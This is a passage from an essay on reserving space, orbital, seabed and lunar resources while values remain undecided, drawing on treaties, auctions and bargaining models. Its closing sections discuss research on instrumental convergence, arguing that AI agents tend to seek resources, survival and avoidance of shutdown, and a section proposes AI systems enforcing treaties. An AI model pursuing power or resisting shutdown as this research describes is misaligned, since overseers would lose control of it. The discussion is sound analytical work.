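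In July 2026 the FCC (2026) adopted the ITU's timetable for operators that don't seek priority over later systems. Viasat, a satellite company, warned that longer deadlines would encourage operators to ask for more satellites than they could launch. The FCC answered that a system without priority is less able to obstruct others, and that its owner still pays annual fees.

Operators that do want priority still face the six- and nine-year deadlines. They must also post a $10 million bond, which shrinks as they launch and ends once 90% of the satellites are up, according to a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026). Missing the halfway deadline no longer caps a constellation at the number of satellites already launched. Instead, the operator loses priority to those that applied after it, but can keep building until the nine-year deadline. This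 penalty is gentler on an operator that is still deciding, because it can delay for a few years and lose only its priority, not the right itself.

On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's plan to launch one million orbital data centres. SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040, according to Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) adds a deadline of 2035 for the first tenth. SpaceX has about 11,000 satellites in orbit today. If it launched only the minimum required by each deadline, it would have to launch about 365 a day from 2035 to 2038 and 684 a day for the last two years.

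The FCC's general penalty gives applicants some reason not to exaggerate. Suppose SpaceX has 60,000 data centres in orbit after nine years. Under the ITU's formula, it could keep the right to 600,000, but under the FCC's penalty, it would lose every place it hadn't filled. If it had asked for only 100,000, it would have met the deadline easily and could have kept building.

### Places in the queue for electricity

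Electricity companies have a similar problem with data centres. Developers can wait years for a grid connection, and for a long time a place in the queue cost little. Developers therefore requested connections in several regions for a single planned data centre, and some did so without having a customer. Grid operators had to decide how many power lines to build without being able to tell which requests were real.

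AEP Ohio, a utility serving much of the state, had requests for about 30 gigawatts. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a rule requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell to about 13 gigawatts. Texas passed a law the same year that charges large users at least $100,000 for an initial study and makes them disclose duplicate requests.

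Ohio's rule lets a developer leave its connection idle for 12 years if it keeps paying. The drop of more than half suggests that many requests were speculative, but some may have come from serious developers who couldn't commit so much money.

### The Moon

No one can file a claim to an empty site on the Moon. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which binds all the major space powers, forbids states to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. But other articles protect what a state puts there. The state keeps control of its equipment, may build stations, and can expect others to act with "due regard" for its interests.

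Nelson and Schuman argue in *Return to the Moon* that these articles are compatible only if occupying ground is not in itself appropriation. They add that nobody knows how long an occupation can last before it becomes appropriation. Hardware from the Apollo missions has sat on the Moon for more than fifty years without causing a dispute. In practice, then, a state secures a site by placing an object on it, and keeps the site as long as the object stays there.

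That rewards whoever lands first. On 5 August 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, announced plans for a 100-kilowatt nuclear reactor on the Moon by 2030. He described the part of the Moon with both ice and sunlight as the best and said, "We want to get there first and claim that for America." Nelson and Schuman note that NASA's written directive on the reactor contained no such claim, so Duffy may have chosen the wrong word. But they worry that other governments will start to talk, and then act, the same way.

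A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell whatever they extract from an asteroid or the Moon. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed their own laws. Supporters compare this to fishing, where nobody owns the sea but a crew owns its catch. The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of "space resources"* points out that, unlike fish, lunar ice isn't replenished after someone takes it. And on a small asteroid, a single mine might occupy the whole body, so a right to the extracted material would in effect be a right to the asteroid itself.

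These laws are almost the opposite of what Arden needs. It can own a tonne of ice by digging it up, but it gains no right to ice it leaves in place. If its citizens think the ice might be worth more undisturbed, they have no legal way to keep it that way while they decide.

The Artemis Accords are non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020. Dozens more countries have joined since, but not China or Russia. The Accords provide for safety zones, areas around an operation where others should give notice and coordinate before acting. A zone should be reasonable in size and end when the operation does. A country that wants to hold a site therefore has to keep operating there, though running a modest instrument might be enough.

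Hanlon (2023) warned a US House subcommittee in her testimony, *The Mineral Supply Chain and the New Space Race*, that the first to arrive will decide what counts as reasonable. She asked how countries that had signed the Artemis Accords could complain if China landed at the lunar south pole and declared a zone 20 kilometres across. Such a zone would cover about 314 square kilometres, and the best sites near the pole are much smaller. Hanlon added that the Outer Space Treaty doesn't define due regard. In a 2015 case, international arbitrators interpreted the phrase by weighing the rights affected, the extent of the harm, the importance of the activity and the alternatives available, so nobody can be sure in advance how a dispute would be decided.

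A register might remove some of the uncertainty. *One Small Step* (Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen, 2023) proposes that states register the place, timeline and type of each planned operation on a celestial body, with arbitration if two plans conflict. The types it lists are extracting resources for sale, scientific research and routine maintenance. Arden couldn't honestly choose any of these, because it doesn't yet know what it wants the site for. The register would need another category for sites held for a later decision, with a limit on how many one state could hold that way.

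A working group of the UN's space committee has been discussing space resources since 2022. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025), a report from a left-wing British think tank, describes the main positions. The United States, Luxembourg and Japan defend private ownership of extracted material. Russia maintains that space belongs to everyone, so no country's law can give its companies the right to mine there. Britain has suggested agreeing on scientific use first and commercial mining later. The group's plan runs to 2027 and is meant to produce non-binding recommended principles. As of 2026, states still have no agreed way to reserve a site they aren't using.

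In 2019, a group of officials, lawyers and companies that met in The Hague made recommendations that included "priority rights" to search for and recover space resources. An operator could then have had a recognised right before it started to dig. Common Wealth objects that the same proposals ruled out compulsory profit-sharing.

### The seabed

The ocean floor is subject to a kind of legal right that does not exist for the Moon. Hanlon traces the principle behind it to 1967, when Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed international control of the seabed beyond national waters. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that this seabed and its minerals were the common heritage of mankind, and that no state or person could appropriate them. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention created the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to manage them.

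The Authority grants exploration contracts, each for one type of mineral. A company needs a member state to sponsor it. For the metal-rich lumps called polymetallic nodules, it pays a $500,000 application fee and then has the sole right to explore an area of up to about 75,000 square kilometres for 15 years. It must survey the area and report on its surveys every year, but it doesn't have to mine, which would need a separate contract. The Authority can extend a contract by five years at a time, including when market conditions don't yet justify mining.

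The International Seabed Authority signed its first exploration contracts in 2001 and 2002, and extended them in 2016 and again in 2021. Nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially, but holders have learned about it because their contracts require them to study both the minerals and the animals living among them. This requirement keeps out some speculators and produces knowledge that makes a later choice better than an early one. Most of that knowledge helps with mining, however, so the surveys may still favour that use.

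The convention also sets aside areas of seabed for those who can't yet mine them. A company from a rich country has to find an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses one half and reserves it for developing countries or for a future mining enterprise of its own. Because the company doesn't know which half it will get, it has good reason to divide the area fairly.

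Reserving an area for poorer countries hasn't kept it for later, though. Nauru and Tonga sponsored two companies that obtained contracts in reserved areas in 2011 and 2012. Both companies now belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that is among the industry's most eager to start mining. Much of the share meant for latecomers has therefore passed to that firm, with the consent of the states it was meant to help. A small state with no ships of its own may reasonably prefer some income today to a mine it might never be able to build.

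The larger weakness is that a contract binds only those who accept the Authority. The United States never joined the convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law, and within a week The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for a permit to mine between Hawaii and Mexico. The Authority objected that no state may license mining there on its own. In January 2026 the American agency in charge began letting companies apply for exploration and mining rights together.

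Until then, the American system had allowed just as much delay. Lockheed Martin holds two US exploration licences that date from 1984, and it has never mined under either. For forty years it was easy to leave the nodules alone, because nobody could make money from them. Arden's right would have to hold up after mining became profitable, and seabed rights have only just begun to be tested in that way.

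### Telling reflection from speculation

To a regulator, Arden's government would look much like Tonga's in 1990. Arden wants time to think, while Tonga wanted to lease its orbital slots to others, but the regulator can see only that each has registered a right and isn't using it.

Each regime has to decide whether holders must use a resource to keep their right to it, and either choice causes problems. A use requirement stops speculators from holding a resource idle for long, but it also forces people who are honestly undecided to start using it too early, as homesteaders did on the American frontier. If holders can keep a right without using it, the undecided can wait, but anyone can also file for 5,000 satellites in the hope that some will turn out to be worth launching. Others then file early to protect themselves, and the competition becomes one to register claims rather than to launch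 satellites.

A strict rule that claimants must use a resource is weaker than it looks, because token use can satisfy it. An operator can keep thousands of places in orbit for years with one satellite, and a country might hold a lunar crater with one instrument. Such rules shut out those who can't launch anything but do little to stop a large power from hoarding.

Charging holders for unused rights works better, as the fall in Ohio's requests suggests. Suppose a right will be worth 100 to whoever finally uses it, and a speculator has a 2% chance of selling it for that much, for an expected gain of 2. A fee of 0.5 a year would cost 5 over ten years, so the speculator would not claim the right. Arden gained 40 by choosing later in the earlier option-value example, so it would willingly pay the fee.

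But a fee selects people by how much money they have or expect to make, which is only loosely related to how seriously they are thinking. A group that wanted to leave an asteroid untouched forever would never earn anything from it, yet would have to pay for as long as it held the right. Charging less to holders who bind themselves not to build would help such a group, but it would reward one answer before people had finished reflecting. A rich power could also afford to hold everything. A limit on each holder's total would prevent this, provided the regulator could spot holdings registered under other names.

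### Antarctica's frozen claims

States agreed that nothing anyone did in Antarctica would count for or against a territorial claim. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent by the 1950s, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that was trying to land at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

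Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which 12 countries signed in 1959, left all these disagreements unresolved. Signing did not require a country to give up its own claim or recognize anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no country can make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Nothing a country does in Antarctica during that time can strengthen or weaken a claim, so building a new base does not improve its title to the land.

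The Antarctic Treaty has no end date, so territorial claims in Antarctica don't lapse, and a country can leave its claim unused indefinitely without legal disadvantage. Australia still claims 42% of the continent.

Claimants have not fully trusted the Antarctic Treaty. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to one of its bases, where in 1978 she gave birth to the first person known to have been born on the continent. In 2004 Australia sent a UN commission its data on the seabed off its Antarctic territory and asked it not to examine them for the time being. Neither act can strengthen a claim while the treaty is in force, but both might help if it ended.

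Early activity still brings some advantage. The treaty ended the competition for land but left a much milder one for voting rights. Countries that joined later can vote on how to run Antarctica only if they carry out substantial research there, which usually means building a station or sending an expedition. Seventeen have qualified this way, alongside the original 12.

The best argument for a freeze is that Antarctica's voting members could change their minds about mining without closing a mine or compensating an owner, because nobody had started to dig. In 1988 they agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Australia and France then refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead. From 2048 any voting member can call a conference to review the ban, but the members can't lift it without agreeing on binding rules for mining.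 Arden wants the same freedom to change decisions about the asteroids.

The parties to a freeze also need to agree on little. Arden and Boral would only have to agree that nothing either did in the asteroid belt in the next ten years would count towards owning it. They could still disagree about who owns the belt and what it is for. Each would keep any claim it already has, and much of the reason to hurry would be gone.

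The Antarctic example may be a weak guide to asteroids, because Antarctica was easy to leave alone. Mining under kilometres of ice has never been profitable, so few people have badly wanted to break the freeze. Antarctica's protection is also mainly legal. If Boral's machines doubled every month, an Antarctic rule would deny Boral title to the asteroids they consumed but leave it with the machines. A freeze on asteroids would have to cover building as well as ownership, as the 1991 ban covers mining. That is a much bigger request, close to asking Boral to hold off altogether.

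Another objection is that a freeze preserves whatever unfairness existed when it began. The seven claims to Antarctica date from the first half of the twentieth century, when much of Asia and Africa was under colonial rule. Malaysia made this complaint at the UN in the 1980s, arguing that a small group of countries had no right to manage the continent for everyone else. A freeze in space today would favor countries that already have rockets, unless it cancelled early claims instead of preserving them.

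A freeze harms people who could have used the resource. Hanlon argues that mining in space would benefit everyone by supplying new materials, taking pressure off the Earth's environment and reducing dependence on badly paid workers in places such as Congo's cobalt mines. If she is right, a ten-year freeze would prolong that dependence by ten years. This loss would be real, though small compared with a permanent mistake affecting the whole solar system, and an agreement could allow a few small mines in space during the freeze.

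### Keeping space a commons

Common Wealth would go further than a freeze. It argues that the Outer Space Treaty already makes space a commons, which nobody may own and everyone may use, and that national laws on extracted material are an attempt to enclose it. A first-come, first-served system would favour rich countries and billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, because they can already afford to go. Common Wealth wants space to stay in common ownership, with fair sharing of whatever people produce there.

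Hanlon rejects the label "commons" because the treaty never uses the word and because she thinks a commons needs global government, which has rarely worked well. She also argues that an asteroid mine far from Earth would have little effect on anyone's health or environment, unlike pollution of the sea or air. Common Wealth reports that other opponents believe people take care of their own property but deplete shared resources. A 2022 paper for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested a compromise in which an international committee would rent out plots of the Moon for limited periods. Tenants would have to show that they could improve their plots, so this too would exclude anyone who wanted to leave a plot alone.

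The argument about harm is weaker for very advanced AI than for a single mine. Mining nickel on a remote asteroid has little effect on people on Earth, but they would be greatly affected if someone turned the asteroid into machines that made their owner impossible to resist. Hanlon's other objection is harder to answer. A commons without an authority does not protect Arden, since Boral is free to use everything first. A commons with an authority needs members powerful enough to restrain Boral, which in practice means Boral has to join.

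Common ownership decides in advance that no group may keep a part of space for itself, even if long reflection were to favour dividing space among communities that want to live apart. Private ownership also decides the question in advance, by letting owners keep parts of space, and is probably harder to undo because owners will defend what they have.

States have already tried to create a commons while deferring the rules for its use. The 1979 Moon Agreement declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind but leaves its members to write detailed mining rules when mining is about to become feasible. By then, however, the leading countries will have a good idea of who will mine and little reason to accept rules that share the proceeds. The United States, China and Russia have never joined the agreement.

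## Agreeing on shares before the winner is known

Rivals could agree on shares while they are still unsure who will win, whereas the members of the Moon Agreement put off the rules for sharing. Arden and Boral might agree to split the solar system in half, without saying what either half is for. If both kept the agreement, neither would have to put machines on an asteroid just to stop the other from taking it.

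### A certain half or a chance of everything

Fin Moorhouse analysed a deal of this kind in a March 2026 Forethought essay on early agreements. In the example, two great powers each control 10 units of resources today. One will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. Each has an even chance of winning.

The gamble gives each power about 5,000 units on average, the same as an even split. But the split is better if extra resources matter less to a power the more it has. Moorhouse assumes logarithmic utility, under which every tenfold increase is worth the same amount. If 1 unit is worth 0 and 10,000 units are worth 4, an even chance of each is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each power should therefore accept any guaranteed share above 100 units, including the 5,000 it would get from an even split.

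More generally, a power with probability *p* of winning should accept any share above 10^(4*p*) units. The table applies this formula to different odds.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite should accept | Least the other side should accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
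| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Both powers will accept an even split as long as each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Outside that range, the favourite will want more than half.

The gain shrinks because a power that is nearly sure of winning has little to insure against. Moorhouse shows that both sides should expect it to shrink even if the odds are already uneven. Suppose the favourite's chance is 80% today and is equally likely to be 70% or 90% next year. There would be 9,353 units to bargain over at 70% and 6,016 at 90%, an average of 7,685, compared with 8,409 today. The favourite may still want to wait, because its fallback improves on average. The weaker side can then offer it a larger share to sign now.

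A late deal would still divide all 10,000 units, so by waiting the powers lose only their insurance against becoming the underdog. Suppose they always split the last column of the table evenly. If they sign at even odds, each gets 5,000. If they wait until one is a 90% favourite, it gets about 6,990 and the other gets 3,010. Before they know which will be the favourite, that prospect is worth about 4,590 to each. If they wait until the odds are 99 to 1, it is worth only about 2,050. Arden can therefore take some time to think about the terms without losing much, provided the favourite is still willing to sign at the end.

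These figures depend heavily on logarithmic utility. If the value of resources grew with their square root instead, each power would want at least 2,550 units at even odds, and an even split would satisfy both only if neither had more than about a 70% chance of winning. A power that valued every unit equally would gain nothing from the deal. The figures also depend on how much the loser keeps. If the winner got 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, the gamble would be worth 3,000 units at even odds, even under logarithmic utility.

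How much Arden values extra resources is partly a moral question. A totalist may value the last galaxy as much as the first, while someone who mainly wants good lives for people on Earth has little use for a second galaxy. Arden would have to sign the agreement before its citizens had settled that question.

### Keeping the winner to the deal

The side that turns out stronger has an obvious reason to break its promise. Moorhouse accepts that sanctions and a bad reputation won't restrain a power that can take nearly everything, and no higher authority can force it to share.

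The same arithmetic shows when a power would be tempted to break the deal. Suppose Boral has 5,000 units under the deal and could try to seize all 10,000, but would be left with 1 if it failed. Under logarithmic utility, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 92%, so enforcement would only have to stop either side from becoming nearly certain of victory. But if Boral valued every unit equally, it would break the deal as soon as its chance passed 50%.

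Both sides can keep the balance by growing in step and retaliating against small breaches. This works only if each side can see the other's strength, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons relied on a similar idea, with satellites and inspectors to check compliance.

Machines that copy themselves quickly make this difficult. Suppose Arden and Boral agree to double their industry once a year, but Boral secretly doubles its own every month. Boral will have 1.9 times as many machines as Arden after one month and 45 times as many after six. MacAskill and Moorhouse think automated industry might double every few years or even months, and note that fruit flies can double their biomass in less than a week. If Boral could double its industry every week, it would have about 19 times as many machines as Arden after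 the first month.

The two powers could also deliberately stay vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons so that neither side could attack without fearing retaliation. Arden and Boral might likewise leave their factories open to sabotage. This would mean giving up the defence dominance that makes idle claims safe, so Arden would have to choose between the two kinds of protection.

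AI research is harder to monitor than large-scale building. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill argues that industrial growth is generally visible and takes longer, which makes it easier to regulate. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the discussion of the scenario, a commenter suggested that if researchers found a very efficient way to build superintelligence and both governments knew about it, each could run many such systems in secret.

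AI might also help with enforcement. Moorhouse suggests that it could check compliance without revealing other secrets. Each power could hand some of its weapons to an AI that would enforce the treaty even against that power, though the other power would need to verify that the AI would do this. The powers could also create a joint military force under AI control. In the past, any force strong enough to police great powers would have been the first thing they tried to capture, so the AI would have to be impossible to tamper with. Moorhouse is unsure whether such a deal could hold, but is more hopeful than not.

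A shorter deal requires less trust. The first agreement might cover only resources that people could use within 20 years, with new talks near the end. But whichever side was stronger by then would get better terms, and both sides would know this from the start, so they might spend the last few years of the deal racing to become stronger.

*On Owning Galaxies* dismisses the idea that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. If that is right, Arden's half is only as secure as the force that backs it. Even on Moorhouse's more hopeful view, the deal spares Arden from occupying asteroids early, but Arden still has to keep up with Boral's growth unless both agree to expand slowly.

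### Bargaining without knowing the result

Arden and Boral may need longer to agree on terms than the contest takes to produce a winner. Christiano raised this problem in his 2021 proposal to separate deliberation from competition. If two people talk at a comfortable pace while their AI systems compete at full speed, one of them may become far more powerful before they have agreed on anything. Both would have preferred to promise early on to treat each other with respect, but the winner no longer needs that promise.

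He suggested some minimal agreements they could make in a hurry. They might promise not to look at the result until they had reached a fuller agreement. That would make it hard to control the AI systems, because citizens can't correct a delegate without seeing what it has done. They might instead promise that, long after the contest, the winner will divide the resources according to a detailed prediction of what both sides would have agreed to if neither had seen the result. That leaves time to build a good predictor, but the winner will probably run it.

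Christiano's strangest idea would give the winner a reason to be generous. Suppose Arden wins, and later simulates a world in which Boral won, to see how Boral would have treated Arden. If the simulation is good enough, the simulated Boral can't tell that its victory isn't real. Arden then has to consider that its own victory might be simulated by Boral, the real winner, to decide how kindly to treat Arden. Both would then negotiate without knowing who had won. Christiano called these approaches weird and said he had no real solution, though he worried about this problem less than about persuasion.

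### Who gets what

An agreement that covers more than two powers needs a rule for dividing space among everyone. According to *How to make the future better*, the likely default is "seizers keepers", under which whoever grabs a resource first holds it indefinitely. That default favours whoever is most powerful when settlement begins.

Its supporters argue that people will invest in space only if they can keep the rewards. The Economic Report of the President (2021) praised American policies for strengthening investors' confidence and encouraging innovation. In an exchange in The Space Review from about 2004, one writer wanted to auction property rights on the Moon, while another, Alan Wasser, wanted a race for them. A defence of the race, also in The Space Review, compared it to the search for a cure. Patents reward the company that finds a cure first, and auctioning the right to look for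 one would probably produce it later. Arden doesn't want the fastest possible result, so in Arden's case the comparison is a reason to avoid a race.

An auction avoids the waste of a race and lets the buyer leave the purchase idle, but it favours whoever is richest at the time. *If stars were given out today* calculates the result of dividing stars in proportion to people's present wealth. A star in the Milky Way would cost about $4,500, and Elon Musk, then worth $432 billion, would get about 100 million of them. If eight billion people shared the galaxy's 100 billion stars equally, each would get about 12.

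There is a precedent for selling something that nobody has owned before. The first American auction of radio frequencies raised more than $600 million, though Moorhouse recalls that people treated the first serious proposal for one as a joke. A government could share the proceeds of a space auction among its citizens, but the money wouldn't give them a say in what the buyers did with the stars.

Equal shares require a decision about who counts. Friedman and Bennett, in *Space Development Property Rights Legal Considerations*, say that a headcount for an equal dividend would have to be instantaneous, because people would otherwise have children or migrate to get more of it. Digital people could increase their numbers much faster by copying themselves. The shares also need a careful definition. *Splitting the Sun Equally* proposes equal entitlements to sunlight, but notes that its scheme doesn't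 protect the light that now reaches Earth, and suggests heavy fees for blocking that light.

Equal shares may not stay equal for long. In the 1990s, Russia gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders ended up with most of the property. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* warns of the same result if people can sell their claims to space, and proposes banning such sales, as many countries ban selling organs. A ban would stop people from giving up their shares before thinking about them, but it would also prevent useful trades.

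The same post suggests dividing only the nearest 1,000 light years now and leaving each further shell for a later process. The second shell has seven times the volume of the first region, so most decisions would come after people had seen how the first division turned out. But those who did well in the first round might be strong enough to take the rest.

| Rule | Whom it favours | What happens to someone who is still undecided |
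|---|---|---|
| Finders keepers | The most powerful when settlement begins | Must seize a share and defend it |
| Auction | The richest at the time of sale | Must pay for a share before knowing its use |
| Equal shares that people can sell | Everyone in the headcount, then the buyers | Can wait, unless short of money |
| Equal shares that nobody can sell | Everyone in the headcount | Can wait, but can't trade |
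| Division in stages | Whoever controls the later rounds | Can wait for most of space |
| Temporary ban on claims | Whoever is strongest when it ends | Can wait until then |

### Bans that expire and bans that start later

A temporary ban needs no agreement on shares. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests banning the ownership or use of certain kinds or quantities of space resources, or requiring several countries to approve any claim to them. Such a ban would greatly reduce how far industry could grow. It would still favour whoever grew fastest on Earth, because they would be best placed to launch when the ban ended.

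MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that every law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A more practical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and talks started five years later on permanent agreements, which came into force four years after that. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

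Calendar time may be a poor measure if AI does much of the thinking, so MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. That would suit questions that AI can answer quickly. But if Torges is right that people's values change at a human pace, a ban measured in computation could end long before Arden's citizens were ready.

The rule for what happens if countries can't agree to renew the ban matters as much as the renewal date. If the ban lapses, the country most ready to launch has a reason to block the talks. If it continues, any country happy with the ban can make it permanent by blocking them. A fallback that neither side likes, such as a small fixed mining quota for each, would give both a reason to negotiate.

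MacAskill also proposes "if... then" norms, which would take effect only after an intelligence explosion began, or once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. He thinks the governments and companies concerned don't discuss large-scale settlement seriously, presumably because they consider it extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years. A country that holds this view would expect to give up very little by signing.

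A threshold of 1% might leave little time to act. A space economy 1% the size of Earth's would need fewer than seven doublings to reach the size of Earth's economy. That would take almost seven years if it doubled every year, but less than seven months if it doubled every month. Countries would need inspectors and penalties in place before the threshold was reached. They would also have to agree on what counts as the space economy, since some definitions include satellite television, which has little to do with mining asteroids.

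*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that signing a treaty now could be a mistake if superintelligent AI would later help people write a better one. An expiry date would partly solve this problem, but countries that had done well under the old treaty would help decide what replaced it.

### Whose reflection counts

Dividing space into shares leaves open how each share will be used, but it decides how much each side's conclusions will matter. Suppose that Arden's citizens eventually want to leave most of space wild, while Boral's want to fill it with people. An even split would leave about half of space wild. If Boral had been the favourite to win and had obtained 90%, at most 10% would stay wild, even if Arden had the better argument. The shares would matter much less if both countries reached the same conclusion.

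Bargaining before the winner is known protects rivals who might win, but hardly anyone else, and many people might get no share at all. *How to make the future better* asks whether an equal division should include future generations and digital people, and what to do about people who don't value distant stars. Smaller countries would have little influence over a deal between great powers. By Moorhouse's formula, a country with a 1% chance of winning should accept 1.1 units out of 10,000.

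Moorhouse compares early deals to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of society without knowing their position in it. John Harsanyi argued that people in that situation would choose the rules that give the most welfare overall. But Arden and Boral already know that they are great powers, so their ignorance is only partial.

The usual reply is that owners with different values can trade. Arden may care most about leaving nearby planets alone, while Boral wants energy and doesn't mind where it comes from. Arden could give Boral many distant stars in exchange for Boral's part of the solar system, and both would get most of what they wanted. Moorhouse thinks that people who are unsure about morality should prefer a future with several value systems to one that depends on a single view being right. MacAskill hopes that if people with different moral views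 keep some power, the better arguments will gain acceptance over time, and those who still disagree will be able to compromise.

People could agree to let shares depend on what reflection finds. In one of Moorhouse's examples, there is a 10% chance that totalism is correct. Ava believes that resources would do 100 times as much good if it is, while Ben values them equally either way. Without a deal, each will have 50 units. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if totalism proves correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 units to 50.4, while the good Ava expects to do almost doubles. They would need an arbiter they both trusted to decide whether totalism is correct, perhaps an AI model that they chose together, but choosing it could also become a dispute about values.

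MacAskill argued in his Forethought essay on path dependence that the first allocation of star systems would strongly influence the final one, even if owners later traded some of them. Someone who starts with nothing has nothing to trade. Trade also can't fully satisfy a person who thinks that no one should create great suffering anywhere, if others can demand a lot in return for stopping.

Distance makes trade harder to enforce. In its proposal for guards on probes, Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to use some resources as Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, prefers. In return, Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before finding out. A trusted AI guard in each galaxy could enforce the contract.

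Moorhouse suggests limiting early deals to ownership and capping how much anyone can commit, perhaps at 10% of a person's eventual claim. A deal could also include a clause that lets a later AI model cancel it if the terms were unwise given what people knew when they signed. Moorhouse admits it would be hard to tell real mistakes from bad luck. A cap is simpler, but it weakens the deal between Arden and Boral. If they agreed on how to split only a tenth of the solar system, they would lose little from an unwise split, but they would still be racing for the rest.

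## Whether a claim can be neutral between values

Even with a deal, Arden would hold resources before its citizens had decided how to use them. Its government would like to promise that this favours nobody. Under that promise, people who want asteroid cities, solar power or untouched rock would each have the same chance of winning the argument as before. Whether a government could honestly promise that depends on what it means by "neutral".

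### Aim, justification and effect

Political philosophers have mostly discussed neutrality as a duty of the state, and they use the word in several senses. A policy has neutrality of aim if the people who make it don't intend to favour any value. It has neutrality of justification if their reasons for it don't appeal to any value that others dispute. It has neutrality of effect if it leaves all values equally well placed.

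Suppose a government closes shops on Sundays to give workers a common day of rest. It doesn't mean to favour any religion, and nearly everyone values rest, so the law may be neutral in both aim and justification. But its effect isn't neutral, because it suits Christians better than Jews, whose day of rest is Saturday.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political*, the choice between these senses must depend on why anyone wants neutrality. Arden wants it because a biased claim would spoil the reflection it is supposed to protect. Good intentions can't prevent that, so the proposal needs neutrality of effect, which is the hardest kind to achieve.

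Justifying a claim neutrally is also harder than it looks. Arden makes its claim because its citizens may learn something and should be free to act on it. That reason appeals to people who are unsure, but someone who believes that scripture has already settled what the heavens are for sees little point in ten years of open-minded inquiry.

John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty has the same difficulty, as *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* explains. On the philosopher Charles Larmore's reading, Mill's rules about when the state may interfere are neutral between ways of life. But Mill defends the rules by appealing to the value of individuality, which many people dispute. Similarly, Arden's claim might treat every later use alike and still rest on a preference for thinking things over.

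### Resources as help with almost any goal

The best argument for neutrality, adapted from a worry about AI, is that matter and energy are useful for nearly everything. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, including resources and their own survival. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. Under his instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, better technology and acquiring resources.

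Bostrom warned that resources help with almost any goal. Advocates of early claims can use the same point as reassurance, because it implies that someone can gather resources without taking sides on how they should be used.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. They defined power as the agent's average ability to collect reward across many possible reward functions. To decide what "most" reward functions favour, they took a reward function and shuffled which states received which rewards.

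Suppose an asteroid has four possible final uses, each worth a different amount. Arden can either build a mine today or wait and choose among a city, a telescope and a nature reserve. There are 24 ways to assign the values to the uses. The mine is best in six of them, so waiting is better in the other 18.

The proof has strict conditions. The agent must follow an optimal plan in a world with finitely many states. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that the states in the smaller set can be relabeled so that they all appear in the larger. The results that apply most widely also assume that the agent cares only about its average reward in the very long run. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

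The paper's theorems are about keeping options open. It only conjectures that agents would go on to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In one example, a robot is in a room with a vase, and for most reward functions it does better not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it would reduce the robot's options. The mathematics therefore supports Arden's decision to defer much more directly than its decision to claim.

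### What counts as an option

The counting also depends on how someone lists the options. In many models used for this counting, shutting an agent down puts it in a single state that it can never leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting implies that most reward functions favour going there. One can answer that the states in Dreamland are too alike to count separately, but then the number of states is no longer a good guide to what an agent would do.

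Arden faces the same problem when it lists the uses of an asteroid. If its engineers have 1,000 factory designs, leaving the asteroid alone is one option out of 1,001, and a claim that rules it out seems to keep 99.9% of the options open. If the list has only two entries, "build" and "leave alone", the same claim rules out half. Whoever writes the list has to decide which differences between uses matter, which is partly a value judgment.

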